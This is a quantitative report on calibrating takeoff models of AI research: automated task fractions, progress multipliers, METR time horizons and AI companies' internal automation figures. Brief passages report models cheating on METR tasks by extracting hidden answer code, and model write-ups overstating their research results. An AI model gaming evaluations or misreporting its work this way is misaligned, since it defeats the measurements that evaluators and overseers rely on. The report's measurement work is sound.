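# Evidence for setting automated task fractions and speedup multipliers in models of AI research

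## The two inputs and the quantities that connect them

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does much of the research that improves AI. This research consists of devising better ways to train AI systems, writing code to test them, running experiments on large numbers of specialised chips and interpreting the results. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now do part of it, mainly the coding, so each improvement in AI can help bring about the next. Takeoff models estimate how strong this feedback is and where it leads.

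Every such calculation needs a starting value for how much AI contributes to AI research today. Some modellers use an automated task fraction, which is the share of AI research work that AI can do, or does, in place of people. Others use a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research as a whole advances because of AI. Neither number alone determines the other. If AI took over 30% of the work, research might go 20% or 40% faster, depending on how much it relies on things other than labor.

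The starting value matters a good deal, as a very simple model shows. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the gain from AI coding help (the speedup minus one) doubles at a steady rate until AI reaches the level of an Automated Coder. At that level, an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses are a coding speedup of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20 at the Automated Coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the speedup today is only 1.2, it takes about 33 months.

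These forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, and in November 2026 a new starting value substantially changed their forecasts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Until then, the forecaster with the earliest prediction had given even odds that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the forecasters now thought it likely to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

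### Which models use which number

Tom Davidson's model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses a task fraction. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes to their work profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough chips to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people doing the tasks.

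The fraction of tasks that AI can perform rises with "effective compute", which is the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In Davidson's best-guess settings, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10^32 arithmetic operations (measured with 2020 algorithms) and all of them at 10^36. As the fraction rises, AI takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute, and therefore the fraction, grow faster. The median estimate of the time from 20% to 100% was about three years for tasks across the economy and a little over four for tasks within software and hardware research.

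Davidson converts the fraction of tasks automated into a multiplier on output. If AI automates half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, while AI keeps pace on its own half, so output at least doubles. In general, automating a share x multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). The gain may be larger, because AI can do far more of the automated work than people did, and the extra work can partly make up for the limited output on the remaining tasks. Under his best guess for how far it does so, the multiplier is at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks would then multiply output by between 1.25 and nearly 2, and automating 50% would multiply it by between 2 and 8.

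Other models share this design. *GATE* (2025) models AI automation in the wider economy and maps effective compute to the tasks AI can automate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) centers its forecast on the fraction of automatable tasks, which rises along an S-shaped curve and approaches 100% without reaching it.

The progress multiplier comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. In early 2026 the fictional company at its centre makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI, which is a multiplier of 1.5. A companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), fully defines the multiplier as the number of weeks the leading AI project would need without recent AI to match one week of progress with it, assuming the project can't add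 much computing power in either case. The paper then assigns multipliers to future milestones: 5 for an AI that outperforms the best human coder, 25 for one that outperforms the best human researcher, and 250 and 2,000 for two grades of superintelligence. It interpolates between these milestones and doesn't use a task fraction in the calculation.

The same group's later AI Futures Model contains both numbers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how it covers coding and "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The share of coding tasks that AI can automate rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. The model combines human and AI coding work with the computing power available for experiments and the level of research taste to calculate a progress multiplier, which the group now calls "AI software R&D uplift". An estimate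 of today's coding speedup helps set the position of the curve, so the modellers infer the task fraction from a speedup rather than observing it directly. The change of method made the median date for a superhuman coder about five years later. About two of those years came from modelling a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, partly because research gets harder as it advances.

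### From a faster task to faster research

Most evidence about AI's usefulness concerns single tasks or single people rather than the progress multiplier. Four quantities connect the two, in this order: task speedup, value uplift, labor uplift and the progress multiplier itself. Each is usually smaller than the one before it.

Task speedup is how many times faster someone finishes a given task with AI than without it. A programmer who writes a feature in one hour instead of three has a task speedup of 3.

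Value uplift is the change in how much worthwhile work a person delivers. It is smaller than the task speedup for two reasons. First, people use AI for only part of their job. In a February 2026 analysis of records from coding agents, METR (2026) pointed out that such records leave out everything people do without AI, so a tenfold time saving in the records does not mean ten times the value. Second, people change what they work on. METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the time saving is large, but the dashboard isn't that important to the project. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was a speed gain of 3 times and a value gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. These figures are self-reported, but the value gain is smaller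 than the speed gain, as expected.

In a May 2026 note, METR (2026) gives a simple example of how speed and value can differ. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The same work now takes six hours, an uplift of 1.33 on old tasks. If the engineer still spends half the day on each activity, they produce four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken twelve hours before, so the uplift on new tasks is 1.5.

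The value uplift must lie between 1.33 and 1.5, provided that doubling all the work doubles its value and that the engineer spends time where it is worth most. With AI, the engineer could have done 1.33 times as much of the old mix, so value rose by a factor of at least 1.33. Without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new mix in a day, so value rose by a factor of at most 1.5. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the uplift is 1.41.

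The bounds are tight here because AI made only a modest difference. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that the new-task figure can exceed the value by any factor when people take up "Cadillac tasks", which they would never have done before. One of them began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one at the first attempt. Apps that would have taken him months now took minutes. But he had built essentially no software for himself before, which is good evidence that the apps were never worth much to him relative to the time they would have taken. The bounds also depend on people judging correctly where AI helps. Someone who uses AI because it is fun, or who misjudges the time saved, can fall outside them.

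Labor uplift is the ratio of the useful research work a person or team produces with AI to what they would produce without it. For a single researcher, it amounts to the value uplift. For a whole staff, it tends to be lower than the figures individuals report, because the heaviest AI users also report the largest gains, as METR found in its survey, and the staff average includes everyone else.

The meaning of a productivity gain also depends on whether it is compared with having faster staff or more staff. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), an essay about Anthropic's claim for its Mythos Preview model, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research distinguishes "serial" acceleration, where staff do everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking, from "parallel" acceleration, where there are X times as many staff. He judges a parallel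 gain much less useful than a serial one of the same size. Under the default settings of the AI Futures Model, having four times as many coders is worth about as much as having the same coders work twice as fast.

The progress multiplier is smaller still, because research needs computing power as well as labor. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week will still need them if its code is written faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that their superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but they give it a progress multiplier of only 5, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

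### Putting numbers on the links

The simplest way from a task speedup to a labor uplift is the fixed-proportions formula:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of pre-AI work time that AI affects, and s is the speedup on that share. If the old workload took one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − f and the affected part now takes f/s, so the overall speedup is one divided by their sum. The formula assumes that research needs coding and other work in a constant ratio, so extra code cannot make up for a shortage of ideas. Under this assumption, the overall speedup equals METR's uplift on old tasks, which is also 1.33 for the engineer above. It is therefore a cautious estimate for anyone who can usefully shift towards the work that AI has sped up. A constant-elasticity formula relaxes the assumption by letting the modeller choose how easily one kind of work replaces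 another.

The word "earlier" in the definition of f is easy to overlook, but it affects the result. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the time coding and now codes three times faster. If the mix of work is unchanged, coding now takes up a quarter of a shorter working day. Putting that current share, 0.25, into the formula gives a speedup of 1.2 instead of the correct 1.5.

For the last link, Greenblatt offers the rule of thumb that the pace of algorithmic progress is roughly proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Because the exponents sum to one, doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Holding computing power fixed isolates the effect of AI, and the multiplier is then the labor uplift to the power 0.55. Greenblatt means serial labor, and he trusts the rule only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. The exponents are his own judgment.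 He also finds labor exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and says the choice makes a pretty big difference.

For example, if AI makes coding 3 times faster and coding used to take half of all work time, the fixed-proportions formula gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3), or 1.5 times the labor output. Raising 1.5 to the power 0.55 gives about 1.25 times the progress. The table repeats the calculation for other coding speedups and for Greenblatt's alternative exponents, always with coding at half of earlier work time.

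| Coding speedup | Labor output | Progress (exponent 0.3) | Progress (exponent 0.55) | Progress (exponent 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.23 | 1.46 | 1.62 |

When coding is half of the work, making it instant at most doubles labor output, because the other half takes as long as before. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated from Greenblatt's exponents that doubling the pace of research requires a labor uplift of about 3.5. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, that uplift is possible only if AI affects tasks that used to take more than 70% of work time.

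The multiplier in the table applies only to algorithmic progress. AI systems also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which faster researchers do little to increase in the short run. Greenblatt estimates that algorithms account for about two thirds of all AI progress. By that estimate, multiplying algorithmic progress by 1.25 multiplies overall AI progress by about 1.17, so it's worth checking which of the two a published multiplier refers to.

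### What calibrating means

Calibrating a takeoff model means giving starting values that measurements support, along with the range those measurements leave open. Kokotajlo's coding speedup, for example, is 2. He treats 1.04, the low end of a METR trial, as something like a lower bound, and one of the higher figures he weighs is an average of 4 from a survey of Anthropic's staff. If coding took up half of earlier work time and the exponent is 0.55, a speedup of 1.04 gives a progress multiplier of 1.01 and a speedup of 4 gives one of 1.30. The gains above one differ by a factor of nearly thirty, which is almost five doublings in a model that extrapolates the gain.

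## Estimating the automated fraction from capability tests

The most direct way to estimate an automated task fraction is to give AI systems a sample of the work that AI researchers do and count how much of it they complete. The calculation has five steps:

1. List the tasks that make up AI research, such as choosing questions, writing code, running experiments, finding errors and interpreting results.
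2. Give each kind of task a weight equal to its share of researchers' time before AI.
3. Run AI systems on a sample of each kind and record how often they succeed.
4. Decide what success rate counts as automated.
5. Add up the weights of the kinds that pass. Alternatively, skip the pass mark, multiply each weight by its success rate and add up the results.

The weights must come from working time before AI, as in the fixed-proportions formula, because a fraction based on current hours could fall as AI improves.

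Capability tests estimate the share of work that AI could do, which may be well above the share it actually does. They also leave out Davidson's conditions about profitability and chips.

### An invented example

Suppose AI researchers used to divide their time as shown in the table below, and capability tests gave the success rates listed there. All the numbers are invented.

| Time a skilled person needs | Share of work time | AI success rate | Share × success rate |
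|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| 4 to 40 hours | 35% | 55% | 19% |
| Over 40 hours | 25% | 15% | 4% |

Weighting each group of tasks by the AI's success rate gives an automated fraction of 59%. If a group counts as automated only when the AI succeeds at least 80% of the time, only the group with the shortest tasks passes, and the fraction is 40%. If the threshold is 50%, the middle group also passes, and the fraction is 75%. The AI is the same in all three cases, but by Davidson's conversion, a fraction of 40% multiplies output by at least 1.7 and a fraction of 75% multiplies it by at least 4.

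The best count depends on what happens when AI fails. Suppose a person hands over a task, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if the AI got it wrong. If the success rate is p and checking takes a fraction c of the time the task would have taken by hand, the person saves a fraction p − c of that time on average. With c at 10%, the total saving in the example is 49% of all work time. With c at 20%, handing over the longest tasks would lose time on average, so people do those themselves, and the total saving is 40%. The 59% figure is right only if checking takes no time. These calculations assume that checks catch every error and that failed attempts are worthless. The saving would be larger if failed drafts were useful, and smaller if checks missed errors.

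A model that succeeds at a task half the time doesn't replace the person who does it. Reliability matters even more when tasks depend on each other. If a project has ten steps and AI gets each right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right in only about 35% of attempts.

The fraction also depends on how work is divided into tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Research is harder to classify, because a three-month project contains many afternoons of coding, but someone also has to decide what to code and notice when the plan isn't working. If half of the work in the longest group could be split into tasks of under 4 hours, with the same success rate as other short tasks, the success-weighted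 fraction would rise from 59% to 68%.

### How METR measures time horizons

The success rates in such a calculation could come from METR's measurements. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

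METR then gives a model the tools it needs and runs it six times on each task. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

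A January 2026 note by one of the method's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that a model can replace with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). People often read it as the length of time a model can work alone, but when models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

An AI with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks may also do some of them reliably and always fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the middle group in the example may well include tasks that AI does reliably. If these made up a third of the group, the strict count would rise from 40% to about 52%, but a company would benefit only if it could tell in advance which tasks they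 were.

METR's human testers come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. An established researcher who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so a task that takes 8 hours in METR's tests corresponds to less than 8 hours of that researcher's time. Applying METR's horizon directly to a breakdown of researchers' hours will therefore give too high an automated fraction.

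### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take humans at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. Soon afterwards, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the model solved most of it. The human times for the few very long tasks that remained were often guesses. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

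METR then built a harder suite, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025.

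The update also compares models directly with skilled people who tried the same METR coding and optimization tasks, and the models usually match or beat them. For setting the automated task fraction, this comparison is in some ways better evidence than a time horizon, because a model that does a task as well as a professional could plausibly take it over, however long the task is.

The results are weaker where no program can score the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Evaluation design is part of AI safety research, so the models failed at a real research task, though only one. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are improving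 at this kind of work too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar".

METR's title for the update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and there are several reasons for this:

- **Human times are expensive.** Timing two people on each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work. Most human times in the new suite are estimates.
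- **Judgment is hard to score.** The suite contains few tasks that depend on it, so it is difficult to predict how fast models will improve at them.
- **Models cheat.** When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software.

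### From a horizon to a fraction

A modeller can use the curve's formula to turn a horizon into success rates for tasks of any length, but needs a second point on the curve to find k. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon of 4.5 hours, a sixth as long. This ratio, assumed for illustration, makes k about 0.77. The model then succeeds on 88% of 2-hour tasks, 65% of 12-hour tasks and 27% of 100-hour tasks. If these lengths represent the three groups in the invented example, the success-weighted fraction is 65%. Another doubling of the horizon would raise it to 73%.

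ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's time horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the calculation above, this would lower the fraction from 65% to 53% or raise it to 75%. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, because METR's averages include only successful attempts.

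A March analysis by METR (2026), however, suggests that correcting for noise in the human times might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% (with a possible range of 0% to 60%) and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%.

The growth rate of horizons is more certain than their level. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This helps people who extrapolate horizons to forecast dates, but a starting value for the task fraction depends on the level.

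The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 earlier tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, and then increases at a roughly steady rate. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modeller who assumes that each doubling of the horizon represents the same gain in ability will misread the early part of the trend.

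### Tests of whole research projects

The success rate on the longest tasks is the weakest part of any such estimate, because applying METR's curve to a project of several months means extrapolating far beyond the tasks used to fit it. A few groups have instead given AI systems a research question and judged the results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method that improved performance as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. In this recent technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced it. They could run experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

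OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though their training data included the human method. The task therefore no longer tested invention for them. Any test based on published research has this limitation, because each question tests invention only in models trained before the answer was published.

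The 15% is a share of a performance gain, so it doesn't mean that AI can do 15% of the work of inventing a training method. The human result was also a high standard, because it was a published success and many ideas that researchers try don't get that far. A typical researcher with the same budget might fall short of it too. Even so, Owen and Bye (2026), who summarised the results, call them underwhelming, and the results are hard to reconcile with a high success rate on this kind of project.

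In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions on which other researchers had completed but not yet published work, to keep the agents from relying on published answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. The team identified five recurring kinds of failure in the agents' logs, and a second model running in different software failed in the same ways. According to the newsletter *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the team recorded its predictions before the runs, which makes the results harder to explain away. However, two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own.

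Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it had agents improve a measured result by repeated experiment, without internet access. Models differed a lot in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the best solutions all resembled published ones.

AI also falls short on some shorter work when people judge it by a professional standard. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, conclude that AI can "not yet" automate this work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a test of newer models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which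 combines many benchmark results into one number. Again, none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

These failures lower the automated fraction very little if the modeller weights by time and success. In the invented example, setting the success rate on the longest group to zero lowers the fraction only from 59% to 55%. The effect on research could be much larger, because choosing questions and interpreting results determine whether the rest of the work has any value. The agents in the Kirgis study completed the engineering but still produced two papers that the judges rejected. A time-weighted fraction would count most of that work as automated.

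### Checkable tasks and real work

A more general reason to expect capability tests to overstate automation is that they favor the kind of work models practice most. Test designers prefer tasks that a program can check, because such tests are cheap to run and their results are hard to dispute. AI companies also prefer such tasks when they train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI found that recent accelerations in AI capabilities were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

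METR has seen the effect in its own tests, where agents did worse on messier tasks and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Code that produces the right output can pass automatic scoring, but a colleague may still refuse to merge it if it is badly organised or has no documentation.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing horizons he derived from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

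These ratios are probably a poor guide to the exact size of the gap. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they aren't direct measurements by METR. Employees may also give AI some tasks that are impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But a much smaller gap would still matter. In the earlier calculation, a horizon five times shorter than 27 hours lowers the automated fraction from 65% to 42%, and one 33 times shorter lowers it to 18%.

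There is also no agreed time horizon at which AI research would be fully automated. A horizon of a few weeks at high reliability might be enough if people could divide every project into week-long pieces with checkable results. But if good research depends on judgment that people build up over years, even a one-year horizon on software tasks might be too short. The choice matters to forecasters because, at the current rate of doubling, the horizon takes about 13 months to grow from a month to a year of working time.

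METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and it doesn't treat high scores on checkable tasks as proof of full automation. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on checkable tasks, based partly on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

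## Estimating the automated fraction from work handed to AI inside companies

Another way to estimate the automated task fraction is to count the work that staff at AI companies already hand over to AI. These counts come from real projects, with the old code and vague requests that capability tests leave out, and they reflect whether people trust AI enough to use it. They also depend on things that have little to do with AI's abilities, such as habits and company rules. The companies decide which figures to publish and how to define them.

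### Anthropic's automation levels

The most detailed disclosure is a graph in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The graph shows how much of the company's AI research its own model, Claude, carries out at each level of automation, and how the shares have changed over time. The levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which rates over sixty research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them. The table gives the August 2026 values, which Park (2026) summarises for Korean readers in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

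| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI does the task from start to finish, with little or no human involvement | 0% |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 3 | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | Over 64% |
| 0–2 | AI adds nothing, helps occasionally or speeds up parts of the task | Under 10% |

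In February 2026, level 4 had accounted for less than 1%. To get these numbers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and grouped them into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. The grader may have the same blind spots as the Claude that investigated the tasks, since both are built on the same model. Park notes that outside verification would need a common method and a check of the grader by a third party or by another company's model.

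The August figures give an automated fraction of 0%, 26% or more than 90%, depending on which level counts as automated. The levels describe who leads the work, whereas a takeoff model requires an estimate of how much human work is left. If the shares refer to working time before AI, and AI saves 85% of that time at level 4, 50% at level 3 and 10% below that (invented figures), the total saving is 55%. By the fixed-proportions formula, staff then get 2.2 times as much done. If AI saves only 60% at level 4, 20% at level 3 and nothing below, the total saving is 28% and staff get 1.4 times as much done. Most of the difference comes from level 3, because most of the work is at that level.

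Level 4 rose from under 1% to 26% of work in six months, but a task can move up a level without saving much more human time. Under the more generous assumptions, moving a quarter of all work from level 3 to level 4 saves an extra 9% of earlier work time. This is a reason for caution about extending the graph, as Lifland and colleagues do to project that AI able to replace all human AI researchers will arrive in late 2027.

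In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude. On average they used it in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate only 0% to 20% of their work. That seems hard to reconcile with the graph's figure of less than 1% at level 4 the following February. One possible explanation is that the staff estimated shares of their own work, while the grader rated whole kinds of task. If Claude could handle one debugging job in five without much help, staff might well report 20%, even though debugging as a whole stayed at level 3.

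### The share of code that AI writes

Companies more often publish the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than from people. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's August risk report described Claude's share of merged code less precisely, as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

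People easily mistake what such a percentage measures. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) describes a widely shared post that misreported 80% of merged code as 80% of engineers.

Google's figures have a similar problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Google later raised this to about 75%, with engineers approving what AI drafts, but Particle News pointed out that the company hadn't defined "new code". It could mean lines, accepted suggestions or whole merged changes, and these measures can differ a lot. If a programmer accepts an AI suggestion and then rewrites half of it, the suggestion counts as accepted, but only some of its lines are merged.

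Even when it is well defined, the share of lines written by AI is a poor measure of human involvement, because AI can write nearly all the lines in a change while a person decides what the change should do. The share of changes that need no human steering would be more useful, but it would still count changes rather than hours, and the changes that AI can make alone are probably smaller than average.

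### How the denominator changes the answer

Suppose AI writes 90% of the lines of code a hypothetical lab merges, coding took up 30% of work time before AI, and staff now fully hand over 20% of their tasks to AI. Someone could defend 90%, 27% (90% of 30%) or 20% as the lab's automated fraction. The last column of the table applies Davidson's minimum conversion, 1/(1 − x), to each.

| Fraction | What it measures | Minimum output multiplier |
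|---|---|---|
| 90% | AI's share of merged lines | 10 |
| 27% | AI's share of merged lines times coding's share of earlier work time | 1.37 |
| 20% | Share of tasks that staff hand over completely | 1.25 |

The 90% figure is correct for the lab's code, but using it in a model of AI research as a whole would be a serious mistake because it leaves out 70% of the work.

The 27% figure has a better denominator, but it relies on the unlikely assumptions that people used to spend equal time on every line and now spend none on the lines AI writes. If the 10% of lines that people still write are the hard ones and used to take half of all coding time, AI has taken over 15% of the earlier work. If all lines are equally hard but directing and reviewing AI takes a third as long as writing its lines by hand did, the saving is 18%.

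It is less clear whether 20% is too high or too low. It could be too high because a count of tasks gives a five-minute fix the same weight as a month-long project. If the tasks that staff hand over used to take half as long as the others on average, they made up only 11% of work time. It could be too low because counting only complete handovers ignores the time AI saves on everything else, which at Anthropic would include all of level 3.

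The hours run by AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, are a worse guide. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Counting these hours equally would give an automated fraction of 86%. But an agent may take an hour to do what a person would do in ten minutes, or do a day's work in that hour, and several agents may try the same problem. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 "agent-workdays" has the same weakness. As The Rundown AI explains, OpenAI added up the time its agents ran and divided it into eight-hour days, which doesn't show how much useful research they produced. The figure also counts people in support roles as researchers.

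Spending is another possible denominator. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than to people. The Rundown AI reports that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. If a researcher cost the company $2,000 a day (an invented figure), AI would make up at least 23% of the combined cost for the median researcher and 78% for someone at the 90th percentile. These are shares of cost, not of work automated, so a cheaper model that did the same work would lower them. They also rely on the prices outside customers pay, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what it pays to run the models.

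### Tasks that nobody did before

The automated fraction also depends on whether the task list comes from before or after AI changed the work. Suppose a team used to do 100 tasks of equal length, and AI now does 20 of them. Because small jobs take so little effort with AI, the team also has it do 60 extra tasks that nobody bothered with before. AI now does 80 of the 160 tasks on the new list, or 50%, but only 20% of the tasks on the old one.

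Anthropic's 2025 staff study found that engineers were taking on tasks they had previously neglected. They estimated that about 27% of the work they did with Claude would otherwise not have happened. If Claude was involved in 60% of all work, these new tasks made up about 16% of the total. Excluding them, Claude was involved in 44 of the remaining 84 percentage points, or about 52% of the work that staff would have done anyway. The correction from 60% to 52% is modest, but it grows as new tasks make up more of the work.

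The estimated automated fraction can become very large if people value new tasks by the human time they would have taken. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. If a team of ten had Claude do it in one month alongside the team's normal work, the team would have supplied ten person-months of labor and Claude 48 by this estimate. AI would then appear to have done 83% of the work, even if no one else's job had changed. The fixes were clearly useful but, like the Cadillac tasks that Cunningham and Whitfill describe, probably worth less than the time they would have taken by hand.

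Anthropic's graph is based on tasks from July 2026, so it shows a fraction of today's work. The task list will include jobs that staff took up only because of AI, which probably raises the share at the higher levels. But people may stop mentioning small steps in messages and records once AI handles them reliably. Those steps would then drop off the list, which would lower the share. Chan and colleagues expect people to shift towards checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly, which would add new human tasks. Other tasks might disappear. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo to summarise results, which might not be needed if AI systems have other ways of communicating with each other.

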